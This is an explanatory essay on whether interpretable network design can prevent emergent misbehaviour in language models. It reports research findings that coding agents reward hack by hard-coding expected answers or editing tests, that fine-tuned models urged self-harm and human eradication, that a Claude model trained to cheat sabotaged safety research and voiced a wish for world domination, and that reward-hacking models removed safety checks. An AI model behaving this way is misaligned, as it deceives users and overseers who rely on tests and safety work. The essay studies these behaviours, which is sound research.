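# Can interpretable design prevent emergent misbehaviour in large learned systems?

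## What is emergent misbehaviour, and what is interpretable design?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, computer code or actions on a computer by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers choose the data and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well, instead of writing the rules it follows. Systems made this way sometimes do harmful or unwanted things that their developers neither specified nor predicted. This is called emergent misbehaviour. Interpretable design, one proposed remedy, means building or training a network so that people can follow its workings, in the hope that they can then find the bad parts and leave them out.

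Coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files and for writing and running programs, are a convenient example. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that such agents produce more code than any developer can review, so people judge the work largely by automated tests. An agent can pass a test without solving the problem, by writing the expected answers into the program or by editing the test file. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where both shortcuts were possible, and saw explicit reward hacking from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a stricter set-up, in which one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so no correct program can pass them all. The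 instructions also forbid the agent to alter the tests or write special cases for them.

Developers do not intend reward hacking. They now expect some of it in general and have benchmarks for it, but they mostly cannot predict which agent will do it, on which task, or how.

### How training shapes a network

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model outputs a probability for every candidate. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

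The probabilities come out of a long chain of simple arithmetic. The smallest link is the neuron, a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function φ:

activation = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of φ turns any negative total into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged, so the neuron outputs zero until its inputs pass a threshold. Activations change with every input, but the weights and biases, together called parameters, stay fixed after training and hold whatever the network has learned. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

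Most leading language models arrange their neurons in an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and runs that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in relevant information from earlier tokens: Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank", which the nearby words "water", "mud" and "fish" shift from a financial institution to the side of a river. The feedforward part, made of neurons like the one above, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at layer l as

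hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where h is the token's vector, a the output of attention and f the output of the feedforward part. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, which makes it an obvious place for researchers to look when they want to know what a network has worked out so far. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for each possible next token and the scores into probabilities.

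At the start the weights are random and the predictions worthless. Pretraining improves them. The procedure takes a passage from a very large collection of text, has the network predict each next token, and measures the error with a number called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If the text above continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

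new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The procedure repeats this over trillions of tokens.

That formula contains no term for grammar, facts or good conduct. Beckmann and Queloz explain that training will build the distinction between the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge into the network if and only if it helps to predict text. Interpretability researchers call a property of the input that a network represents a feature. Networks can learn unwanted regularities in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model which repeatedly encounters "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men only. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

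A pretrained model continues text but is not yet much of an assistant, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller and more specific data. In instruction tuning, for example, they use questions and commands paired with suitable responses. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check. If that check is a set of tests, training strengthens whatever made the tests pass. A hard-coded answer that passes earns the same reward as an honest solution, regardless of what the user intended. This is a plausible origin for the habit in coding agents, but we cannot tell from a benchmark score alone at which stage of training it arose.

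### Two meanings of "emergent"

The best-known use of "emergent" in this field concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As scale increases, performance stays near random guessing and then rises sharply. In three-digit addition, a standard example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

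How sudden such jumps are depends partly on the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p. It gets the whole answer right with probability p³, so a steady climb in p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the score from about 13% to 73%. Later researchers found that several of the jumps smooth out under a more gradual measure. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on some of these tasks improves while accuracy still looks flat. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

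Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their definition does not require a jump. Their example is GPT-3, a 2020 model that could pick up a new task from a description in its prompt, an ability its makers had neither trained for nor foreseen.

The two meanings often apply to the same behaviour, as they do to GPT-3's ability, but not always. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel, and compared how often the results passed two sets of tests. The agents could see one set, which checks features one at a time, but not the other, which combines the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, and the gap between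 the two sets was larger for smaller models. Reward hacking of this kind is emergent in the sense of Bommasani and colleagues, since nobody built it in, yet by this measure it shrinks as models improve. A theory of sudden jumps would do little to explain it. The dispute over interpretable design is mainly about behaviour that nobody specified, whatever the size of the model. This includes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones.

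Some scientists think both usages are too loose. In complexity science, according to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a property is emergent only if it allows a new and shorter description of the system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, fluid dynamics lets an engineer predict the flow of water from pressure and mass without tracking molecules. By this definition, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. People tend to call misbehaviour emergent when they mean that it is hard to understand. If it were emergent in this stricter sense, it would have a compact description, which Krakauer and colleagues think could be used for control and design. It is unclear whether language models allow many such descriptions. Krakauer and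 colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic that even simple responses seem to need an enormous causal graph to describe faithfully.

### Building for legibility or explaining afterwards

Most work on understanding networks is post hoc interpretability, in which developers train a model for performance alone and researchers then try to explain it. Some post hoc methods vary the input and observe how the output changes. Others examine the model's internal activations, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express those activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

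*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, separates interpretable design from post hoc methods by a test of causal necessity. In an interpretable design, the components people interpret also compute the model's output, so changing them directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder normally fails this test because it is separate from the model, which runs exactly as before if a researcher deletes it.

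Changing a neuron in an ordinary network also alters the output, so being on the path to the output is not enough to pass the test. The component must also mean something to a human reader, and according to the survey, the field has no accepted measure of that. Some designs keep performance up by adding a side channel that carries information around the readable part. Gao and colleagues still count these as interpretable designs, with some loss of fidelity.

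Post hoc work, which explains a model after training, can also reveal ways to change its behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge. But such explanations are incomplete, because an autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, and nobody can be sure that the remainder is harmless.

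Interpretable design is meant to close that gap, but researchers still disagree about how much performance it sacrifices. Sharkey and colleagues reported in January 2025 that many attempts to train networks to have interpretable activations had not performed competitively. They also reported that superposition, in which networks are thought to store several features in overlapping directions, had returned. Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about combining interpretability with performance, but they say that most of the designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

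### Five families of design

The survey sorts interpretable designs into five families according to what makes them readable, though some designs belong to more than one.

Functional transparency makes the arithmetic itself legible. The oldest example is the generalised additive model, which computes its answer as a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A hospital that used an additive model to estimate a patient's risk could plot curves for age and blood pressure and read each contribution off the graph. The basic model cannot represent a danger that arises only when the two combine. Later versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which take more computation to evaluate and to fit.

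Concept alignment gives the variables inside the network names that people understand. In a concept bottleneck model, one part scores the input on a list of concepts, and another computes the answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might first score "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" and then name the species. If the list leaves out something that matters, the model loses that information and becomes less accurate.

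Representational decomposability means splitting the network's internal vectors into pieces that people can work with one at a time. The Backpack language model keeps several fixed vectors for each word, roughly one per sense, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Because the vectors are only added together, a person can edit one without changing the others. This design is poorly suited to meanings that depend on more complicated interactions between senses.

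Explicit modularity sends different inputs through different parts of the network. In a mixture of experts, a router passes each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and its choices show which experts handled which tokens. Engineers adopted this design chiefly to make models larger with little extra computation. They therefore train ordinary routers to spread tokens evenly, and an expert need not specialise in anything a person would recognise. Some newer versions route by task or language family. Others divide the layer into hundreds of thousands of very small experts, in the hope that each will handle a single feature.

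The last family, latent sparsity, keeps the standard transformer and changes how developers train it. In a weight-sparse transformer, training holds most of the weights at zero, so any behaviour has to run through a small number of connections, which a researcher may be able to trace. These networks run inefficiently on present hardware and are somewhat less capable. Gao and colleagues warn that sparse connections do not guarantee clear meanings, since a unit with few connections can still respond to several unrelated things.

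### Cause, legibility and removal

Even when people can read a network, someone still has to find the misbehaviour in it and have a way to remove it. Whether interpretable design can prevent emergent misbehaviour therefore involves three questions: whether the cause of the misbehaviour is complex, whether people can read that cause inside the network, and whether a design can remove it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, as the case of the coding agent shows.

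If the agent cheats because its training rewarded passed tests, an outsider could state the cause in one sentence without examining the network. The mechanism may still be complex, because the computation that recognises a test and produces the expected value may be spread over thousands of neurons that also do other things. Conversely, a habit with a complicated cause, such as one learned from millions of scraps of code, might end up as one direction in the residual stream that a researcher can find in an afternoon.

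Finding the mechanism behind an agent's cheating would not show whether developers could remove it. A coding agent has to recognise test files to do honest work, so removing the components that recognise them could ruin its debugging as well as stop its cheating. And if the tests still reward shortcuts, further training may build a new mechanism with the same result. Developers can sometimes prevent one form of cheating without understanding the network's internals, for example by denying the agent permission to change the test files. The agent can still write the expected answers into its program.

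## Why do some researchers think misbehaviour cannot be designed out?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against trying to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, because they think large networks are too complex for such explanations to work. They were replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in April 2025 called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month before Amodei's call, Google DeepMind had announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until then its main method for explaining models from the inside.

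Their essay concerns networks that developers have already trained, so it does not show that nobody could build a more readable one. Pessimists about interpretable design need a further step. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, supplies one from the history of the field. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Large trained networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of weak interactions between their parts.
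2. No explanation short enough for a person to grasp can describe such a system completely.
3. Dangerous behaviour tends to occur in the unusual cases that a short explanation leaves out.
4. Developers cannot avoid the problem by building simpler networks, because those will lose to networks that learn freely with more computation.

If all four are true, nobody can find every source of misbehaviour by reading a competitive network, so nobody can design them all out. Hendrycks and Hiscott still see hope for safety, and want researchers to work from the top down, as psychologists do when they study behaviour without tracing neurons. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. A researcher might record a model's activations during honest and dishonest answers, take the difference between them as a direction for honesty, and add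 that direction to the activations while the model runs. They report that such methods have made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and have removed knowledge that could help someone do harm.

### Complex systems and sudden jumps

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that neural networks, like the weather, are not best understood by following every small part, because complex systems have properties that a smaller number of the same components would lack. Meteorologists, for example, make forecasts without following every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that a single component reveals little compared with the organisation of the whole.

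Abilities that appear suddenly with scale once looked like good evidence for this view. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of them in 2022. One involved Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters, and its makers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google then trained a model of the same broad type with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without the changes that GPT-3's makers had suggested. Nobody could have predicted that from the smaller models' results.

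The next year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researchers' choice of score had created most of the jumps. The effect is the one described earlier for three-digit sums, and it is stronger for longer answers. The probability p of getting a token right may rise smoothly as models grow, but if the errors are independent, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is

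exact success ≈ p^L

A gentler score counts the tokens that are wrong:

expected errors ≈ L × (1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores look like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by 0.5 from each row to the next, but the exact score rises by 9, 15 and then 25 percentage points. At p = 0.5, a model would get the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries, so it would usually score zero on a hundred-question test and appear to lack the ability.

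Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth slopes. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. By choosing a harsh enough score, they also produced a "jump" in image networks, where nobody had reported one. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Two years later, Hendrycks and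 Hiscott wrote nearly the opposite.

Schaeffer and colleagues had removed the jumps on multiple-choice questions by using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. Suppose one model ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A, while another ignores it and gives each of four options 25%. If the right answers are evenly spread, the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better. The error can therefore halve before a model gets any better at picking the right answer, and a smooth curve may hide the point at which it starts to improve. The paper still reports a tipping point with continuous scores that it considers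 more suitable. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper proposes defining emergence by the loss a model has reached in pretraining instead of by its size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also rejects the idea that the jumps disappear, and names modular arithmetic and French-English translation among the tasks where they remain. *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026.

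This dispute matters for forecasting because, if progress is smooth under the right score, developers may be able to predict a dangerous ability from smaller models. But they would have to pick that score in advance, and in practice the harsh score is often the relevant one, since an attack on a server may fail if one command is wrong.

How suddenly a model improves has little to do with whether people can read the network. A model could improve smoothly and remain unreadable, or improve suddenly through a mechanism that is easy to understand. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a forum post from 2023, mentions that researchers have reverse-engineered small networks that "grok", that is, abruptly begin to generalise long after memorising their training examples.

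Without the jumps, the first premise is only that very many parts interact. That is true, but the comparison with weather exaggerates the difficulty. A researcher can read every activation in a network exactly, change one neuron and run the same input again, which no meteorologist can do with the atmosphere. Models survive the loss of a layer, which shows redundancy. Redundancy makes ablation harder to interpret, since other parts may do the work of the missing one, but it does not rule out a mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it a mere assumption that networks reason by processes people could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Neither view is likely to be right about every behaviour.

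### How long a complete explanation must be

The second premise is easiest to see from file sizes. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, someone could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in images, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

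Mathematicians have made versions of this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model, in this sense, must be wrong somewhere. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex task, good performance, an explanation people can understand, and complete faithfulness of that explanation. Since nobody has a formula for understanding, they use length instead, on the ground that people cannot understand an explanation that is too long to read. Their inequality is

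E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[k|e| + 2 log(k|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here X is an input, Y is the correct output, and E is an average over the task. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output, so the first term is small for a good model. The explanation e has |e| characters, each taking up to k symbols to encode. On the right, C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model. If the task is complex, the right-hand side is large, so a good model's explanation has to be long.

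The theorem does not by itself show that a full account of a model must be anywhere near a terabyte long. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, because a program can contain the text and print it. The minimum length the inequality sets for an explanation is therefore close to zero for a one-word verdict, and never much more than a thousand words for a thousand-word answer. This minimum rises if the explanation must also account for the network's internal activations, a case Suzuki and Wang allow for.

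It also covers only explanations that are completely faithful. An explanation that is right about nearly everything might be short, a possibility Suzuki and Wang leave to future work. They advise explaining the parts that matter for the purpose at hand. For example, a developer who wants to stop a coding agent from editing tests needs an explanation of that behaviour, but not of how the agent handles French.

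### What a short explanation leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that partial explanations are not good enough for safety, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those cases. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things encourages people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

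The essay gives several examples of explanations that failed when somebody looked further. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern, but with another set of sentences the neuron responded most strongly to something else. A DeepMind team spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the team slightly changed the format of the questions, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, but one common kind barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged in May 2025 that the returns from all this work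 were "roughly nonexistent".

These failures are a good reason to test an explanation on inputs other than the ones that suggested it, but they do not show that misbehaviour usually occurs only in rare cases. Reward hacking occurs in ordinary programming tasks, and a rough description of a common pattern may be enough to catch most of it. The argument is much stronger for a model that behaves well until it meets an unusual trigger, because an explanation based on normal inputs could easily miss the misbehaviour.

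Representation engineering has the same weakness, however. A direction for honesty summarises a model with hundreds of billions of parameters in a few thousand numbers, and it too may fail in unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that steering only has to work and need not explain anything, but researchers judge whether it works by tests, which also cover a small share of possible situations. If steering is useful despite these gaps, as the essay maintains, then a short and incomplete description of a network can be enough to improve its behaviour. This weakens the argument that people cannot fix anything from the inside because they cannot explain everything.

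Another forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, suggests that the behaviour of an advanced agent in its environment is probably computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it faster than by running the agent there. Reading the weights would then not make prediction any faster. This is a reasonable doubt about predicting exactly what an agent will do, but preventing misbehaviour often requires less. Someone who has checked a chess program's move generator can be sure that the program will never make an illegal move, without knowing what it will play next. This kind of check is difficult for language models because nobody has defined "harmful" as precisely as the rules of chess define an illegal move.

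### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect that deliberately simpler networks will not replace current ones. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees the same pattern repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses more computation overtakes the program. He attributes this pattern to the continuing exponential fall in the cost of computation.

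Most computer chess researchers had tried to encode the special structure of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Computer vision once relied on edges and other hand-picked shapes, but modern networks use almost none of these. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that people should build in only the methods that let a system discover those contents itself.

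If this is right, a concept bottleneck is at a disadvantage, because it depends on the concepts that its designers thought of. Additive models have a similar problem, because they leave out most interactions between inputs. It is less clear how the argument applies to other designs. In a weight-sparse transformer, training still decides which connections to keep and what they compute. Mixtures of experts are at least partly modular, and they are popular because of scaling. Even the vision networks that Sutton approves of have a structure that people chose, convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. His examples are mostly a warning against building in knowledge of a subject, and much less against constraining the form of a network.

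A constraint on form can still be expensive. Suppose a readable network needs ten times as much computation to reach the same ability. Cheaper chips would not close that gap, because competitors can buy them too, and at any time the less readable network would be more capable for the same money. This is probably the most serious version of the argument from competition, and it depends on how much extra computation each design needs, which researchers can measure. It also assumes that buyers and regulators care only about ability. Sutton's cases are about winning games and recognising speech and images, and none concerns harm.

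### Many models that fit equally well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies that readable models must perform worse than opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she agrees with the pessimists that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself. She concludes that people should use models that need no separate explanation.

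Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three.

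On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of both kinds of error.

Such simple models can exist because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four accounts of one killing are all plausible. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with loan data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Seven types of model, including an eight-layer neural network, predicted defaults with average accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. An additive model that people can read had the highest average. A decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72%, and a computer found it in eight seconds.

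This rests on a geometric argument in which every possible model is a point, similar models are close together, and each complex model is assumed to have a simple one within some small distance. If the good models form a large region, many separate balls with that distance as their radius fit inside it, and each ball contains a simple model that is also good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the region is often large. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models tend to fit the randomness, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model. Among these, a larger share perform about as well as the best.

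This argument may not carry over to language models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) claims only that simple models can match complex ones on noisy problems, such as predicting crime or illness from a table of facts. She accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language, which she classes as problems without noise, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. The classification does not quite fit next-word prediction, because "So long and thanks for" has several possible continuations. But the argument also depends on there being a simple model close to every good complex one, and nobody knows of a kind of simple model for which that is true of general text. A decision tree with seven endpoints, for example, is unlikely to match a large language model. Suzuki and Wang observe that text generation was not good enough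 for practical use until large language models arrived.

A weaker form of the argument may still hold. Two networks can reach the same loss with different weights, so one may be easier to read than the other, and it makes sense to train for the easier one. Rudin's example from vision is a network with an added layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and adds up the similarities to name the species. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. People can check which comparisons decided the answer, but the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, remain as hard to read as before.

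### Would anything else be easier to read?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that large language models are hard to understand because of what they have to represent, not because they consist of what critics call giant inscrutable matrices, the large grids of numbers that hold a network's weights. A model that predicts all kinds of human text has to represent much of what people write about, and any other system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be about as hard to understand. The post also compares networks with other ways of building intelligence from many simple units. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, which makes them harder to follow than a computation with fixed steps. On an analogue device, even measuring the strength of one connection could be a major job, whereas a researcher can copy a digital network's weights, edit them and run the network again.

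On this view, as on the pessimists', no simple system will be as capable, and there is little hope of a completely different kind of AI that people can read. This suggests a limit to interpretable design. A better design might make each piece of a network clearer, but a network that has learned a million things about the world will still contain a million things to read. The post doesn't prove its claim about alternatives, and it leaves open the possibility that people may find ways to make current networks more readable.

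The post is nevertheless fairly hopeful about control. Researchers had studied a network that steered a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese, and found a direction in its activations that they could use to make the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. They reported that this was the first and simplest thing they tried, on a network that someone else had trained. The post expresses hope that something as simple might one day remove deception from a sophisticated model. But deception is much broader than an interest in cheese, and it might have no single direction. Researchers can produce a broad kind of misbehaviour on purpose to test whether it can have such a compact cause.

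## Why does training on a narrow bad task make a model bad in general?

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. Each example pairs an ordinary request for code with a reply that has a security hole, such as one that lets an attacker run commands on a database. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, point out that the examples never mention the flaws, in comments or elsewhere, so nothing in them openly expresses a wish to do harm.

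The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for the eradication of humanity. These answers covered so many subjects that their cause looked diffuse, as the pessimists would expect. Researchers can produce the effect at will and compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so it has become the best-studied test of whether misbehaviour has diffuse causes.

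Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it as material for a security course. A model fine-tuned on this version showed little broad misalignment, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The new requests changed what the reply implied about whoever wrote it.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, and also on the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives 20% for GPT-4o on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Drake and Eberstadt cite about 50% for the later GPT-4.1,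 but 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The narrow task does not have to involve code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

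Loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning on a narrow bad task makes a model misaligned in general. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

### Reward hacking as the narrow task

Developers rarely train a model on insecure code on purpose, but they may well reward cheating by accident. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that rewarding cheating can have similar effects. Anthropic's 2026 article *The persona selection model* describes how researchers trained a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks. The model then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the model no longer expressed that desire. This resembles the security-course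 control, where the same behaviour also had a different effect when it was requested.

Training that teaches a model to reward hack does not always make it malicious in general. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking. They also examined a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat about 80% of the time. Both scored 0% on the main test for malicious answers. But both were more likely than honestly trained versions to answer confidently when a question required a tool they did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Testing only for cartoonish malice would have missed these changes, which are arguably more worrying in a coding agent.

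*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the basic finding. It introduces a simple open-source environment for producing reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Reward hacking again made models more misaligned on other tests when no countermeasure was used. Changing the training prompt again reduced this effect.

### Many characters in one network

The leading explanation starts with pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what each of them knows and wants. The same goes for speeches, forum arguments and novels. On this account, a pretrained network can write in the manner of many characters, including villains. The paper calls these characters personas.

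Later training makes the network respond mostly as one character, the helpful assistant. The fine-tuning examples then show this assistant providing insecure code without warning the user, which a careless or malicious assistant would be more likely to do than a competent and honest one. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by making the network's output more like that of the bad character. Such a character would also talk differently about health, money and power, so the change affects answers on those subjects as well.

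Marks and colleagues compare this process to updating a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose there are only two possible characters. Each training example changes the odds between them:

new odds of malicious to helpful = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful)

In an invented example, the odds of the malicious character to the helpful one start at 1 to 99. The malicious character leaves a security hole in half of its replies, and the helpful one in 1%. One insecure reply multiplies the odds by 50, raising the probability of the malicious character from 1% to about 34%. A second raises it to about 96%. But if the user asks for insecure code to show a class, both characters would probably provide it. The reply then multiplies the odds by about one, so they barely move, which is consistent with Betley and colleagues' control.

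The account also covers stranger cases. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which a nineteenth-century writer could reasonably have believed.

A real network does not carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the literal comparison is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, since longer training after pretraining could give a model goals that don't belong to any character.

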